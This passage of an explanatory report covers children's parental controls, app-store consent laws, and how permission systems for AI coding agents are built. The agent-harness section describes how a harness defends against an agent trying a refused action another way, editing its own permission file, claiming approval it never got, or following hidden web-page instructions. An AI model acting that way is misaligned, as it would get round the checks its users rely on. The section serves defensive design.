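People who use AI agents can face the same difficulty. A programmer who doesn't understand a command may ask the coding agent what it does and approve it based on the agent's explanation. That approval is only as reliable as the explanation, unless the programmer can check it against another source.

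### What parents want from chatbot controls

A parent can look at a game before approving it, but can't check in advance everything a chatbot might write. For *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 about 12 simulated exchanges, each with one question from a child and one answer from a chatbot. An AI model wrote the exchanges, and the researchers chose ones that a few other parents had found realistic but had disagreed about.

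Twenty of the 24 parents worried about what a child's question to a chatbot might reveal, such as a wish to hurt someone or break a rule. The worry remained even when the chatbot responded well. When a child asked how to start a small fire in a bedroom without getting caught, the chatbot refused to help, but one parent still thought somebody needed to deal with the child's intentions right away.

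Parents also saw problems with simple refusals. In one exchange, a child asked for the easiest way to open a door without a key, and the chatbot declined. A parent objected that there was "more than one way to look at it." The child might have been locked out at home. Fourteen parents wanted the chatbot to refuse some requests or remove some content, while 19 wanted it to correct the child's understanding, for instance by explaining what was wrong with the request. Sixteen wanted it to send the child to a parent or another source of support.

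These parents wanted moderation that depends on the particular conversation and the child's age, but ChatGPT's parental controls mostly turn whole features on or off. Five parents doubted that any safeguard would hold if a child kept rewording the question.

Some parents wanted full transcripts of their children's conversations and others only summaries, but most preferred an alert when a conversation became worrying. The parents Driscoll and colleagues interviewed wanted to be told about a wider range of sensitive topics than OpenAI's existing alerts cover.

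The parents asked for these alerts without having received them day to day. A parent who reads 12 unusual exchanges in an interview can think about each one, but might start ignoring alerts that arrive every day. Broader alerts would also change what children ask. A teenager who expects an embarrassing question to reach a parent may take it to a chatbot without parental controls. The study included no interviews with children, so it can't show how likely this is.

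### The dispute over monitoring and trust

Critics of heavy monitoring argue that it stops teenagers from learning to manage risks themselves and damages their trust in their parents. In their 2025 position paper, Akter and colleagues call for tools that teenagers and parents run together, with help from trusted relatives and friends. Park, Akter and colleagues (2023) make a similar case in *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety*. They object to control that parents impose alone, but accept that restrictions may protect teenagers from some risks and that teenagers without guidance handle those risks less well than adults do.

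Children's reviews support the claim about trust. One reviewer described growing apart from a father who had installed a monitoring app. The evidence that monitoring causes evasion is weaker. Some reviewers predicted that children of strict parents would hide more, but these reviewers were angry children trying to talk parents out of using an app.

Critics of parental controls often cite *A Matter of Control or Safety* (2018), a survey of parents and teenagers that reports that more parental control went with more online risks. However, parents were more likely to monitor teenagers who had been victimized online, so in many families the victimization may have come before the monitoring.

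Much of the critics' research also comes from one group. Pamela Wisniewski co-authored the app-review study, the Co-oPS studies and both position papers. The Oxford team worked separately but used a framework she had helped develop.

Defenders of firm limits argue that a child's safety matters more than the child's preferences. In the reviews Wang and colleagues collected, one parent wrote that children don't need privacy on social media because other people may prey on them, and another thought children should earn privacy by making good choices. These reviews explain why some parents want close control, but they aren't evidence that it works.

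The Oxford researchers recommend starting with the strictest limits for very young children. Parents would then loosen them as a child grows older or learns to handle risks, with the fewest restrictions by the mid-teens. The researchers haven't tested this design advice. They cite a study of 18 US families in which children aged 5 to 11 relied largely on their parents to deal with online risks. The study supports close involvement by parents, but those parents helped through conversation, so it provides little evidence about firm limits.

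The two sides are mostly talking about different ages. The interviews that support the critics' case were with teenagers aged 13 to 17, and the critics mainly object to separate apps that filter and monitor phones. The app reviews include some younger children, but Ghosh and colleagues aimed many of their recommendations at teenagers and called for more research on younger children. A seven-year-old may well need limits that would harm a 16-year-old.

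Secret monitoring is harder to defend at any age. The California State Assembly cites researchers who concluded that tools designed to hide on a child's device are fundamentally inappropriate for child safety. Parents can set firm limits without secrecy, for example by blocking an app and telling the child why. Secret monitoring also can't deter children, because they don't know about it, whereas some children in the UK survey said a notice to their parents might put them off getting round age checks.

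Secrecy aside, the main disagreement is over how soon parents should loosen the limits. A father in the Co-oPS study wanted to keep some control until his 14-year-old daughter turned 18, while the Oxford researchers would have removed most of it by about age 14.

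## Technical tests and outcome studies

Technical tests show whether a control works as its maker describes, while outcome studies are meant to show whether children are better off when their parents use it. A bedtime limit could pass a technical test by closing Instagram at 10 p.m. every night, but a child who then watched YouTube until midnight would sleep no better.

### How well website filters block

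*To Block Or Not To Block* (Liberato, Affinito and colleagues, 2025) tested six filtering products against a list of the million most popular web domains and recorded what each one blocked. Three were home routers with built-in filters, two were online filtering services, and one was a program, Norton Family. Netgear's router has separate Child, Teen and Adult settings, so the test covered eight configurations.

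All the products except Norton work through the domain name system (DNS), which is roughly a phone book for the internet. When a child types a web address, the device requests the site's numerical address from a DNS server. The filter drops the request or returns a useless answer, so the page never loads. ASUS's router relies on another company, Cloudflare, to decide what to block. TP-Link's router blocks any domain whose name contains one of up to 31 words that the parent has to choose. To simulate a parent choosing these words, the researchers asked ChatGPT for a list.

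To decide what a filter should have blocked, the researchers used site categories from the network company Cisco and counted adult content, gambling, hate and terrorism as unsuitable for children. The table leaves out hate and terrorism because together they contained only 163 domains.

| Configuration | Adult sites blocked | Gambling sites blocked | Education sites blocked | News sites blocked |
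|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norton Family | 74.5% | 75.3% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| OpenDNS FamilyShield | 73.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DNS0.eu Kids | 70.5% | 13.9% | 6.8% | 2.3% |
| ASUS | 63.8% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| TP-Link | 27.7% | 16.9% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Netgear Adult | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Netgear Teen | 5.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Netgear Child | 5.0% | 3.7% | 2.8% | 28.2% |

Norton caught the most, but it also blocked almost a third of the list. A rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that only about one in eight of the domains Norton blocked belonged to the four unsuitable categories, compared with more than nine in ten for OpenDNS. Some of the other domains Norton blocked may have been sites that Cisco had not classified, or that a parent would not mind having blocked. OpenDNS would suit a parent who mainly wants to keep out pornography, but it gives almost no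 protection from betting sites.

Netgear's Child setting blocked more than a quarter of news sites and of government and law sites, yet it let through slightly more adult sites than the Adult setting did. Of the 6,866 domains that the Teen setting blocked, 2,679 opened under the Child setting. Parents would naturally assume that the Child setting blocks everything the looser settings do, and they have no easy way to find out that it doesn't.

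These percentages count domains, not visits. Even Norton left about 8,500 adult sites open. Such a filter could still prevent many accidental encounters, but a teenager looking for pornography needs only one open site. The study also measured only accuracy and did not test whether users could get around a block. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the European Commission's guidelines on age checks, which treat accuracy and resistance to circumvention as separate requirements.

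Liberato and colleagues tested each product once, so the figures may be out of date. Cisco had no category for 22% of the domains, mostly less popular ones. Parents will also disagree about what a filter should block, particularly when it comes to news and health sites.

### Testing Instagram with invented teenagers

What a social media platform shows depends on who is using the account, so an outsider can't test it by running through a list of web addresses. For Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), researchers created accounts for three kinds of people: a teenager trying to get past restrictions, a supervising parent, and someone trying to reach or harass a teenager. They left the teenagers' accounts on Instagram's default settings and tested them when they were new and again after two weeks.

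Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee and whistleblower, did a first round in March 2025. He repeated the work in June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. Meta's website listed 53 safety tools for teenagers on Instagram, and the team tested 47 of them:

| Rating | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No longer available, or ineffective | 30 | 64% |
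| Reduced harm, but with notable limitations | 9 | 19% |
| Worked as advertised | 8 | 17% |

The tools that failed included some central to Teen Accounts, such as the limits on sensitive content and contact from strangers. In several cases, Instagram's own design undid the protection. For example, its search feature recommended self-harm content to teenagers who were searching for something else.

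The 64% combines tools that didn't work with tools that no longer existed. Meta's list was a collection of announcements, and it still included "Take a Break," which Meta had discontinued. The list would have misled a parent about that tool, but the tool's absence isn't evidence of how well the remaining ones work. The percentage also weights every tool equally and doesn't measure how often real teenagers encounter the failures.

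The organizations behind the report include the campaign groups Fairplay, the Molly Rose Foundation and ParentsSOS, which want stricter laws. Two bereaved parents wrote the foreword, which calls for legislation in the United States and Britain. Cybersecurity for Democracy did not help write the section that argues for new laws. Meta called the report "misleading" and "dangerously speculative," according to Value The Markets' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*. Meta is in the best position to show that its tools work and, as Fairplay points out, it could measure how well they protect teenagers and publish the results.

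A second audit, from December 2025 to June 2026, covered Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The Cybersafety Research Center, run by the same two universities, conducted it with support from the nonprofit Heat Initiative, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online*. To pass, a feature had to work as described, and a child had to have a realistic chance of finding and using it. Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working* reported that only 35 of 86 features met both conditions and that the companies largely disputed the findings. Some of the failures let adults message teenagers, according to NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds*.

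Horváth (2026), in *A közösségi oldalak gyerekvédelmi funkcióinak 60 százaléka elbukott egy független teszten*, breaks down the 51 of 86 features that failed the test. The researchers couldn't get nine to work, 34 gave inadequate protection, and eight were too deep in the settings for a child to find. The first two groups make up half of the features tested, and the hidden ones bring the total to 59%. Comparing this with the earlier 64% can't show whether Instagram improved, because the second audit covered more platforms and marked down working tools that were hard to find.

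Horváth also notes that the second audit left out the tools parents operate from their own accounts. Its results therefore concern default protections and children's own settings more than parental controls. In both audits, the failures are more informative than the passes, because one repeatable failure proves that a control can fail, while a pass shows only that it withstood what the testers tried.

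### Whether children are better off

The 2023 review by Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone is the best summary of the older research on outcomes. A search of five databases in March 2021 returned 1,656 articles published since 2010. After removing duplicates and studies that were irrelevant or poorly documented, the reviewers coded 40. Ten of these looked only at which families use parental controls and why. The other 30 reported outcomes, and some reported more than one kind:

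| Outcome of using parental controls | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | 17 | Less exposure to sexual content |
| No change | 12 | No reduction in risk |
| Lost opportunities | 6 | Less freedom to socialize online |
| Harmful | 8 | More family conflict, less trust |

Counting the studies that found benefits is not enough to show that the controls work. Twenty of the 30 studies were surveys, which can show that two things occur together but not that one causes the other. The benefits were also generally small. In one European survey, filter use accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation in children's exposure to sexual content, and in the UK it made no difference.

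Even the more promising results have other explanations. Pupils at an Australian school saw much less pornography after it introduced a parental control app, but the school had also started media literacy lessons and toughened its punishments. A US study of adolescent girls who had been maltreated found that parents' guidance on safety reduced several risks, including sexual solicitation, but that control software alone did not.

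The review contains almost no before-and-after comparisons, and more recent work has not filled that gap. The three-week study by Dumaru and colleagues, for example, compared two control apps with each other, so it can't show whether either is better than using no app.

### Project MYST

Meta studied the question with the University of Chicago in Project MYST (Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends), which surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents. Meta had not published the results, but they emerged in February 2026 at a trial in Los Angeles, where a lawyer for a plaintiff known as Kaley cited the study. Kaley accused social media companies of designing addictive products that had harmed her mental health.

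MYST found that parental and household factors were barely associated with how attentive teenagers said they were to their own social media use, according to 青云 (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. Geo News' *Parental control ineffective to curb kids' social media addiction* went well beyond this by treating the weak association as a lack of effect, and ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social Media Addicted Kids* (2026) made a similar claim in its headline.

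Attentiveness is a different measure from hours of use, since a teenager could be well aware of spending five hours a day on Instagram. Neither measure amounts to a diagnosis of addiction. The finding also isn't a test of Instagram's supervision tools, because "parental and household factors" is a broad category that includes family rules as well as software.

Meta's lawyers argued, reasonably, that MYST measured how teenagers felt and did not diagnose clinical addiction. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that he was unfamiliar with the details, though a document showed that he had approved the project. MYST also found that teenagers who had been through bullying, violence at home or a parent's alcoholism felt less in control of their use.

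A jury found Meta and YouTube liable, according to Screenagers, a campaigning blog. The jury ruled on how the companies designed their platforms, not on whether parental controls work.

A month before the trial disclosures, Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) promoted the company's supervision tools on the grounds that parents "know their teens best and should have the final say." This argument about who should decide could be right even if the tools had little effect on how teenagers use Instagram.

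### Why a correlation near zero proves little

Parents don't turn on controls at random. In one Spanish survey in the 2023 review, nearly half of parents of children aged 6 to 9 said they would start using filters if their child was cyberbullied. When parents react this way, the children with controls include many who already had problems, and this selection effect makes the controls look less effective than they are.

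Suppose a time limit cuts every teenager's social media use by exactly one hour a day. Without it, teenagers who struggle to stop would spend five hours a day on social media and the others three. Parents of struggling teenagers are more likely to set the limit:

| | Struggling teenagers | Other teenagers | Average use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 families with the limit | 75, at 4 hours a day | 25, at 2 hours a day | 3.5 hours |
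| 100 families without the limit | 25, at 5 hours a day | 75, at 3 hours a day | 3.5 hours |

A survey of these 200 families would find no association between the limit and hours of use, even though the limit reduced use for every child who had one. Comparing only struggling teenagers, with and without limits, would reveal the one-hour reduction. But researchers would need to know who was struggling before the parents acted, and they can't reliably learn that from a survey taken at one point in time.

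Selection can also make a control look more effective than it is. The review found that parents who want to be more involved in their children's online lives use controls more. These parents may also talk to their children more, and survey researchers could easily mistake the effects of those conversations for effects of the software. Nobody outside Meta can tell which bias was stronger in MYST, so its result is compatible with controls that help, do nothing or do some harm.

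Following the same children over time helps show what effect parental controls have, but it doesn't settle the question. A Latvian study found that parental controls predicted more compulsive internet use a year later. The paper attributes this to overly strict parenting, but parents may instead have installed the controls because they had noticed the first signs of a problem.

### A trial that could settle it

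A randomized trial would remove the selection problem because chance, not the parents, would decide which families got the control. Researchers could recruit families who don't yet use the control, offer a random half help setting it up, and offer the rest the same help a year later. The researchers would have to compare the two full groups, including families who refused the help or gave up, because dropping those families would bring back the selection problem.

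The measurements would need to start before the offer and cover every device the child uses, or a child who moved from a phone to a games console would appear to have cut down on screen time. They would also need to include sleep, contact from strangers and unwanted spending, which parents care about too, and children should answer questions about these in private. The reviewers also want future studies to check for losses, such as blocked information about health and sexuality.

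Such a trial would have to be large. If a control improved children's sleep by a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much sleep varies between children), researchers would need about 1,570 families in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If only half the families offered help actually used the control, the average difference would halve and the trial would need four times as many families, or about 6,300 per group.

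University researchers would struggle to recruit that many, but a platform could do it easily. Meta or Google could choose at random which parents see an invitation to set up supervision, and let independent researchers analyze what happens to the children. Any parent who wanted the tools could still turn them on.

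## Laws that require a parent's approval for every download

Since mid-2026, Texas's App Store Accountability Act has required app stores to get a parent's approval each time a child or teenager with a new account downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. This amounts to a very large trial of approval requests, although the law wasn't designed as one and app stores don't have to report how parents respond.

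### What the Texas law requires

The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *App Store Accountability Act* (2025) sets out these steps:

1. When someone in Texas creates an account, the app store verifies their age and puts them in one of four tiers: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult.
2. A user under 18 has to link the account to a parent's or guardian's. The store must verify that this person is an adult with legal authority to make decisions for the child.
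3. Each time the child tries to download an app, buy one or make a purchase inside one, the store asks the parent, who can agree or refuse.
4. The store tells the app's developer which tier the user is in and whether the parent has consented.

Developers can use the tiers to adjust their apps, but the tiers don't affect the need for approval, which applies to everyone under 18.

The store must tell the parent which app or purchase the child wants, its age rating and the reasons for that rating. It must also explain what personal data the app would collect or share and how the developer protects that data. Parents learned far less from the password prompts in the FTC's cases.

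The law also bans "blanket consent" to several downloads or purchases at once. A parent therefore can't set a standing rule that allows any free game rated for young children, or use a spending cap in place of individual approvals. If a child wanted to make 20 purchases of $2 each, the parent would have to answer all 20 requests, even if the parent would have allowed $40 of spending a month.

Parents must consent again after a significant change to an app, such as collecting new types of personal data, changing the age rating, or adding advertisements or new ways to spend money. Developers decide whether a change is significant, according to MacRumors' *Apple Bringing App Store Age Verification to Texas* (2026). They may report even small changes to avoid penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, which would send parents more requests, or report too few because they worry about losing users.

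The law exempts certain emergency-service apps and apps from nonprofits that run college admission tests. It also doesn't cover apps that come preinstalled on a phone.

### How the law took effect

In October 2025, the student group Students Engaged in Advancing Texas and two teenagers sued to stop the law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, sued the same day. On December 23, nine days before the law would have taken effect, federal judge Robert Pitman blocked it because it probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He compared it to making a bookstore check every customer's age at the door. He also found that Texas had "not offered any evidence connecting the Act's goals to its methods," as Students Engaged in Advancing Texas (2026) told the Supreme Court.

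The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the Texas law take effect on May 28, 2026, and on June 4 extended that permission until the appeal is over. In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), two of the three judges reasoned that an app listing proposes a commercial deal even when the app is free, because users give their data in exchange. On that view, Texas needs to show only a "reasonable fit" between the law's goals and its methods. The third judge agreed to let the law take effect but did not join this reasoning. The order cites no study of how parents respond to consent requests, so it is not evidence that such requests work.

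On July 6, the Supreme Court refused to block the law while the case continues (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). It did not decide whether the law is constitutional. The Fifth Circuit heard arguments in the appeal on August 4, where Texas's lawyer compared app stores to shopping malls rather than bookstores (Sellers, 2026, *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks*). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December, so the law is probably still in force.

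### Utah, Louisiana and Alabama

Three other states have passed similar laws, but none is in force yet. All three cover many preinstalled apps, which the Texas law leaves out. The table draws on the law firm Wiley Rein's *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026) and on a study for Virginia's legislature, *Bill Study App Store Accountability Act* (Velasco, Allmann and Kuhn, 2026).

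| State | When it takes effect | Who can enforce it | Notable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | In force since May 28, 2026 | The attorney general, and private lawsuits under consumer law | Covers only new accounts |
| Alabama | January 1, 2027, for new accounts; October 1, 2027, for existing ones | The attorney general | The attorney general writes the rules for verifying age |
| Utah | May 6, 2027 | Private lawsuits only | Routine changes to an app's appearance don't require renewed consent |
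| Louisiana | July 1, 2027 | The attorney general | Companies get 45 days to fix a violation |

Utah was the first state to pass such a law, in 2025, but amended it in 2026 to remove the attorney general's power to enforce it. The law's challengers then dropped their lawsuit because they no longer had a state official to sue. Families can sue companies under the law, so a court may still have to decide whether it is constitutional.

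### Sending an age range instead

California and Colorado have instead chosen the age-signal model. The company behind a phone's operating system or app store sends developers the user's age range, and developers must apply suitable protections. Neither state requires a parent to link accounts or approve downloads. California's law takes effect in January 2027 and Colorado's in July 2028.

Suppose a 14-year-old wants to download a drawing app that includes chat. In Texas, a parent has to approve the download but may not notice the chat feature. In California, the parent gets no request, but the developer learns the teenager's age range and could turn off chat with strangers.

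The age-signal model sorts users into age tiers, so it can't cause approval fatigue. Like other tiered systems, it misses differences within a tier, and developers get the same signal for a careful 14-year-old and a reckless one. Much depends on the developer, who knows the app better than any parent but may earn money from the features a parent would want to limit. California's law doesn't specify what a developer must do after learning that a user is a child.

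Texas law also requires app stores to send age ranges to developers, so it adds a parent's decision to the age-signal model. The main question is whether that step improves what children download enough to justify the interruptions.

### The argument that parents will stop reading

Critics of these laws predict approval fatigue. Their argument has four steps:

1. Requiring approval for every download produces many requests.
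2. Most of the requests are harmless.
3. Each request gives the parent little useful information.
4. Parents therefore start approving by reflex and miss the few requests that matter.

If two teenagers set up new accounts with the average of 40 apps each, they might send their parents up to 80 requests, not counting purchases or renewed consents. The true number is probably lower because some of those apps come preinstalled. The requests might also be spread over several years, and a parent who gets one a week may have no trouble reading it.

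Most requests are also probably harmless, because the laws cover bookstores and learning apps as well as social media. But a parent can't always tell from an app's type whether it is safe. A simple game may let strangers contact a child, and parents disagree about what is suitable.

Texas parents are supposed to receive plenty of information, but it may be wrong. Developers assign their own age ratings by answering a questionnaire, and a lower rating gives them a larger audience. Velasco and colleagues cite a five-year study of Google Play in which hundreds of top apps initially had ratings that didn't match their content. They also cite a 2026 study of nearly 6,000 apps available to children, whose privacy labels often differed between Apple's store and Google's. A parent who reads every word of a request could still make a bad decision, and longer explanations may encourage other parents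 to skip them.

Even if requests are frequent, mostly harmless and uninformative, parents won't necessarily approve them by reflex. The paper Velasco and colleagues cite on this point is about cookie banners, the pop-ups in which websites ask permission to track visitors. People have little reason to care about most cookie banners. A request from a child is more personal, and the parent can ask the child about it. But a child who wants a game can also nag, which a website can't do. Researchers have begun to test what people approve when coding agents ask them, but those results may not apply to parents either.

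### The case for one checkpoint

Supporters reply that approval requests should be compared with what parents have now: dozens of separate tools, which many parents leave off. In the FOSI survey, fewer than half of parents used parental controls on smartphones. Velasco and colleagues cite a 2023 Pew survey in which 43% of parents found managing their child's phone time hard and 26% found it easy. Under the Texas law, a teenager with a new account can't download anything until a parent links an account. Texas also argues that parents should be able to "review the commercial transactions" that companies offer their children, according to MediaPost's *Texas Urges Court To Uphold Law Restricting App Downloads* (2026).

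This is a good argument about parents who use no controls. A mother who never opened the settings gains some control if she now reads even half of her son's requests. The argument is weaker for parents who already had a system that suited them. A father who let his 16-year-old install free apps but wanted to approve purchases must now approve both, and the extra requests could make him less careful about the purchases. Students Engaged in Advancing Texas similarly objects that the law replaces parents' own judgment with a single rule for every family.

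Children can also use a service without downloading its app from a store. They can open Instagram in a phone's web browser, for example, or use an app that an adult installed on a shared tablet. Virginia's proposed law would not cover developers who distribute only their own app from their own website. A store can check a user's age once so that each developer doesn't have to, but parents still need other tools to control what happens after the download.

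### What the Virginia study recommends

Velasco and colleagues examined a proposed Virginia law, SB237, that would require consent for each download, much as Texas does. They conclude that existing evidence doesn't show whether parents would consider each mandatory request or click through it reflexively. They recommend against requiring any particular model for now.

Most of the groups the study thanks for information are technology companies or their trade associations, including CCIA, which is suing Texas. This is a reason to check the study's account of the costs, but its main conclusion is sound because no state has yet produced results. Several of its recommendations, such as independent audits of age ratings and published tests of whether parents can use the controls, would also create work for the companies.

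If Virginia does require consent, the study would limit it to apps rated above the child's age and apps that involve purchases. Suppose a 12-year-old wants 60 apps in a year:

| Type of app | Number | Request under the Texas rule? | Request under the Virginia proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated suitable, no purchases | 40 | Yes | No |
| Rated suitable, with purchases | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Rated above the child's age | 5 | Yes | Yes |
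| Total requests | | 60 | 20 |

The parent would answer a third as many requests and still see all five apps with a higher rating. The reduction would be smaller if the child mostly wanted free games, since many of these sell items inside the game. The proposal also relies heavily on accurate ratings. If developers had rated two of the 40 apps too low, the parent would never hear about them, whereas a Texas parent would have a chance to notice. The proposal therefore needs independent audits.

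The study also suggests a dashboard where parents could approve all apps up to a chosen age rating in advance, or set different rules for downloads and purchases. By default, it would require approval for each covered app, so a parent who never opened it would keep the protection. A parent who found the requests excessive could replace some of them with a standing rule. Texas bans such standing rules. The Virginia version seems better because it lets parents who are tired of requests choose which ones to give up instead of approving everything.

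### The missing data

None of the state laws requires companies to publish the data needed to evaluate it. Five figures would do the most to show whether parents are making real decisions:

| Figure | Pattern that suggests approval fatigue | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per child | Parents who receive more requests refuse a smaller share | Children of permissive parents ask more often |
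| Approval rate | It rises over several months | Children learn what their parents refuse and stop asking for it |
| Time to answer | Parents approve unfamiliar apps within seconds of opening the request | The child has already explained the app in person |
| Refusals by age rating | Parents refuse apps rated above the child's age no more often than other apps | Parents think the ratings are too strict |
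| Later reversals | Parents often withdraw an approval soon after giving it | Parents deliberately let the child try the app first |

The approval rate is the easiest figure to publish, but it is also the easiest to misread because it doesn't show which apps parents refused. Suppose two parents each receive 100 requests, five of them for unsuitable apps. One refuses those five. The other approves them and refuses five harmless apps because the requests came at a bad moment. Both parents have an approval rate of 95%, but only the first kept the unsuitable apps from their child.

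Comparing refusals across age ratings would distinguish the two parents, if the ratings are roughly accurate. The most convincing evidence of fatigue would come from following the same parents over time. If they answered faster as requests accumulated and also refused fewer apps rated well above their child's age, inattention would be the most likely cause. A low number of reversals would not be reassuring by itself, because a parent who approves without reading may never look at the app again.

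Velasco and colleagues want app stores to publish how many approval requests they send, how many of those requests parents grant or deny, and how many downloads are blocked and complaints received. That would be a useful start, but their examples don't include how long parents take to answer, how often they refuse apps at each age rating, or how often they later reverse a decision. Apple and Google could probably publish these figures too. The Texas law limits the personal data that stores may collect, but it allows them to collect what they need to obtain consent and keep compliance records, and the companies could publish totals without identifying any family.

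Alabama is a good place to measure the effect on downloads. Its law will extend to existing accounts in October 2027, so researchers could compare what the same children download before and after their parents start receiving requests. Children in states without such a law could serve as a comparison group. A bill before the US Congress would make that harder by setting similar rules nationwide and overriding the state laws.

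## How permission systems for software agents are built

An AI model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers write a program called a harness, which reads the model's replies, runs the commands it proposes and sends back the results. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) sets out 30 decisions that a harness builder has to make, drawn mostly from building a harness named Crewroom.

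### One action, from proposal to record

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy up a project, and the model proposes a command that deletes a folder named `old-reports`. Nothing has happened to the folder yet, because Joshi treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision." The harness then takes these steps:

1. It compares the command with the standing rules. A refuse rule blocks the command, an allow rule lets it run, and an ask rule sends the user an approval request.
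2. If no rule matches, the result depends on the mode, which is the general level of freedom the user has chosen. The harness may run the command, ask the user or leave the decision to an automatic checker.
3. It writes the command to a log.
4. It runs the command inside a sandbox, a set of operating-system limits on which files and network connections the command can reach.
5. It adds the result to the log and reports it to the model and the user.

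The order of the checks matters when rules conflict. A user may have clicked "always allow" for delete commands last month and banned deletions in this project yesterday. In Joshi's design, the system checks refusals first and no later check can overturn them, so the ban applies. A project's files can also contain allow rules, which a stranger may have written, so these rules take effect only after the user says they trust the folder.

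A rule also depends on the harness reading a command exactly as the computer will. A harness that identifies harmless commands by their first word may miss a second command embedded in them. Joshi therefore recommends a strict reading for approving commands and a broader one for refusing them. If the harness can't fully interpret a command under the strict reading, it prompts the user for approval. This leads to more approval requests for unusual but harmless commands.

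These rules are hard to get right. Crewroom failed Joshi's checks on both the order of refusals and the exact reading of commands. Joshi published only the verdicts on these two points, so it is unclear how serious the failures were.

The sandbox limits the damage if a bad command gets through. If it allows changes only inside the project, the delete command could remove `old-reports` but not the user's photos. However, sandbox rules apply to locations rather than to the files themselves, so a command could move a password file out of a blocked folder and read it elsewhere unless the sandbox also blocks the move. An open network connection lets a command send out any secret it can read, but closing the connection stops the agent from installing software it needs.

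Tighter isolation can break ordinary work. One change to Crewroom hid files that might contain passwords. It passed a security review, but a later check found that it also stopped an agent working in a subfolder from reading the project's settings file. A separate computer or virtual machine gives stronger protection, but it costs more and puts the agent in a different environment from the user's.

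The harness logs each command before running it so that a record of it survives a crash. In three trials, Joshi shut Crewroom down abruptly while a command was running. Each time, the restarted program sent the model a message that the outcome was unknown and that it should check before trying again.

The record can still be wrong. In three other trials, Joshi pressed the stop keys four seconds into a 30-second command. Crewroom immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command kept running and finished. A user who tried to stop a deletion this way would believe the folder was safe.

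### Why the rule has to be outside the model

Telling the model never to delete files without asking makes unapproved deletions less likely but can't rule them out, because the model may misread the instruction or come across a web page with hidden instructions to delete something. A check in ordinary program code runs regardless of what the model writes.

Joshi ran a small test of this difference on a harmless habit. A model wrote its closing message twice in 3 of 10 runs. The count was 5 of 10 after Joshi added an instruction not to repeat the message, and 4 of 10 after a further change of wording. Adding a rule to the code that displays messages brought it to zero. Ten runs are too few to show that the instruction made the repetition more frequent, but it clearly didn't solve the problem.

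The model also must not be able to change the rules. If the harness saves "always allow" answers in a file that the agent can edit, the agent can give itself more permissions. In every mode, Joshi tried to write to Crewroom's permission file with each of the agent's file tools and from sandboxed commands, and every attempt failed. The harness must also ignore any claim in the model's own text that an action was already approved.

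Joshi recommends that when the harness refuses an action, it should tell the model who or what refused and that the action did not take place. A bare "denied" may lead the model to try the same thing another way. Nobody knows yet how often models do this, and a clearer message can discourage it but not prevent it.

### What an approval request should do

Joshi sets three requirements for approval requests:

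- **The harness's own warning comes first.** The model writes the description of the command, so a dangerous deletion could arrive labeled "remove temporary files." The user should see the harness's warning before reading that.
- **The harness never answers for the user.** A time limit that turns silence into a refusal would break this rule.
- **Stopping the work withdraws the request.** Without this rule, a user who stops the agent at noon could tap "Allow" on an old notification at two o'clock and delete the folder.

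Joshi also suggests that users should be able to approve a request with a single tap only when the harness has no warning to show, and that a notification on a locked phone should only let them refuse.

If the harness never answers for the user, the agent may wait all night. According to Joshi's notes from testing ten harnesses by hand, only five showed how long a request waits, and four of those wait without any limit. Joshi didn't record the harnesses' versions or the test dates, so nobody can check the count, and some of the products may have changed since.

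When a scheduled task starts at 3 a.m., nobody is there to approve its actions. In this case, Joshi recommends immediately refusing any action that would need approval and telling the model that nobody was there to give it. The user therefore has to decide in advance which actions the task will need.

Joshi turned the 30 decisions into 83 testable statements about how a harness should behave. Most tests replaced the AI model with a stand-in that returned scripted replies, including broken ones, so that Joshi could produce rare failures on demand. In Crewroom, 56 statements had passed a test, 12 rested on reasoning or partial evidence, and 15 were unresolved or false. Joshi then scored Crewroom against a 30-item checklist. It met 11 items and failed 14, and five went untested.

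Approval requests were among the untested items, because Joshi ran the checklist in a mode with no user to ask. The three requirements above had passed earlier tests. But one person built Crewroom, wrote the checklist and did the scoring, and the program isn't public. The study is therefore useful as a list of what can go wrong, but it is weak evidence of how often these problems occur. It also didn't measure how users respond, so it can't show that people make better decisions when they see the warning first.

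### Modes and who may change them

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the post that launched the feature, describes three levels of freedom for the company's coding agent:

| Mode | Before the agent changes a file or runs a command | Anthropic's advice at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | The user approves the action | A safe choice, but the user can't walk away from a long task |
| Auto | An automatic checker lets the action run or blocks it | Less risky than skipping permissions, but still best in an isolated environment |
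| Skipping permissions | Nothing checks the action | Only in an isolated environment |

When the checker blocks an action in auto mode, the agent looks for another approach. If the checker keeps blocking its actions, the user eventually gets an approval request. Anthropic warned that the checker could let a risky action through if the user's intention was ambiguous or if the checker had too little information about the user's systems.

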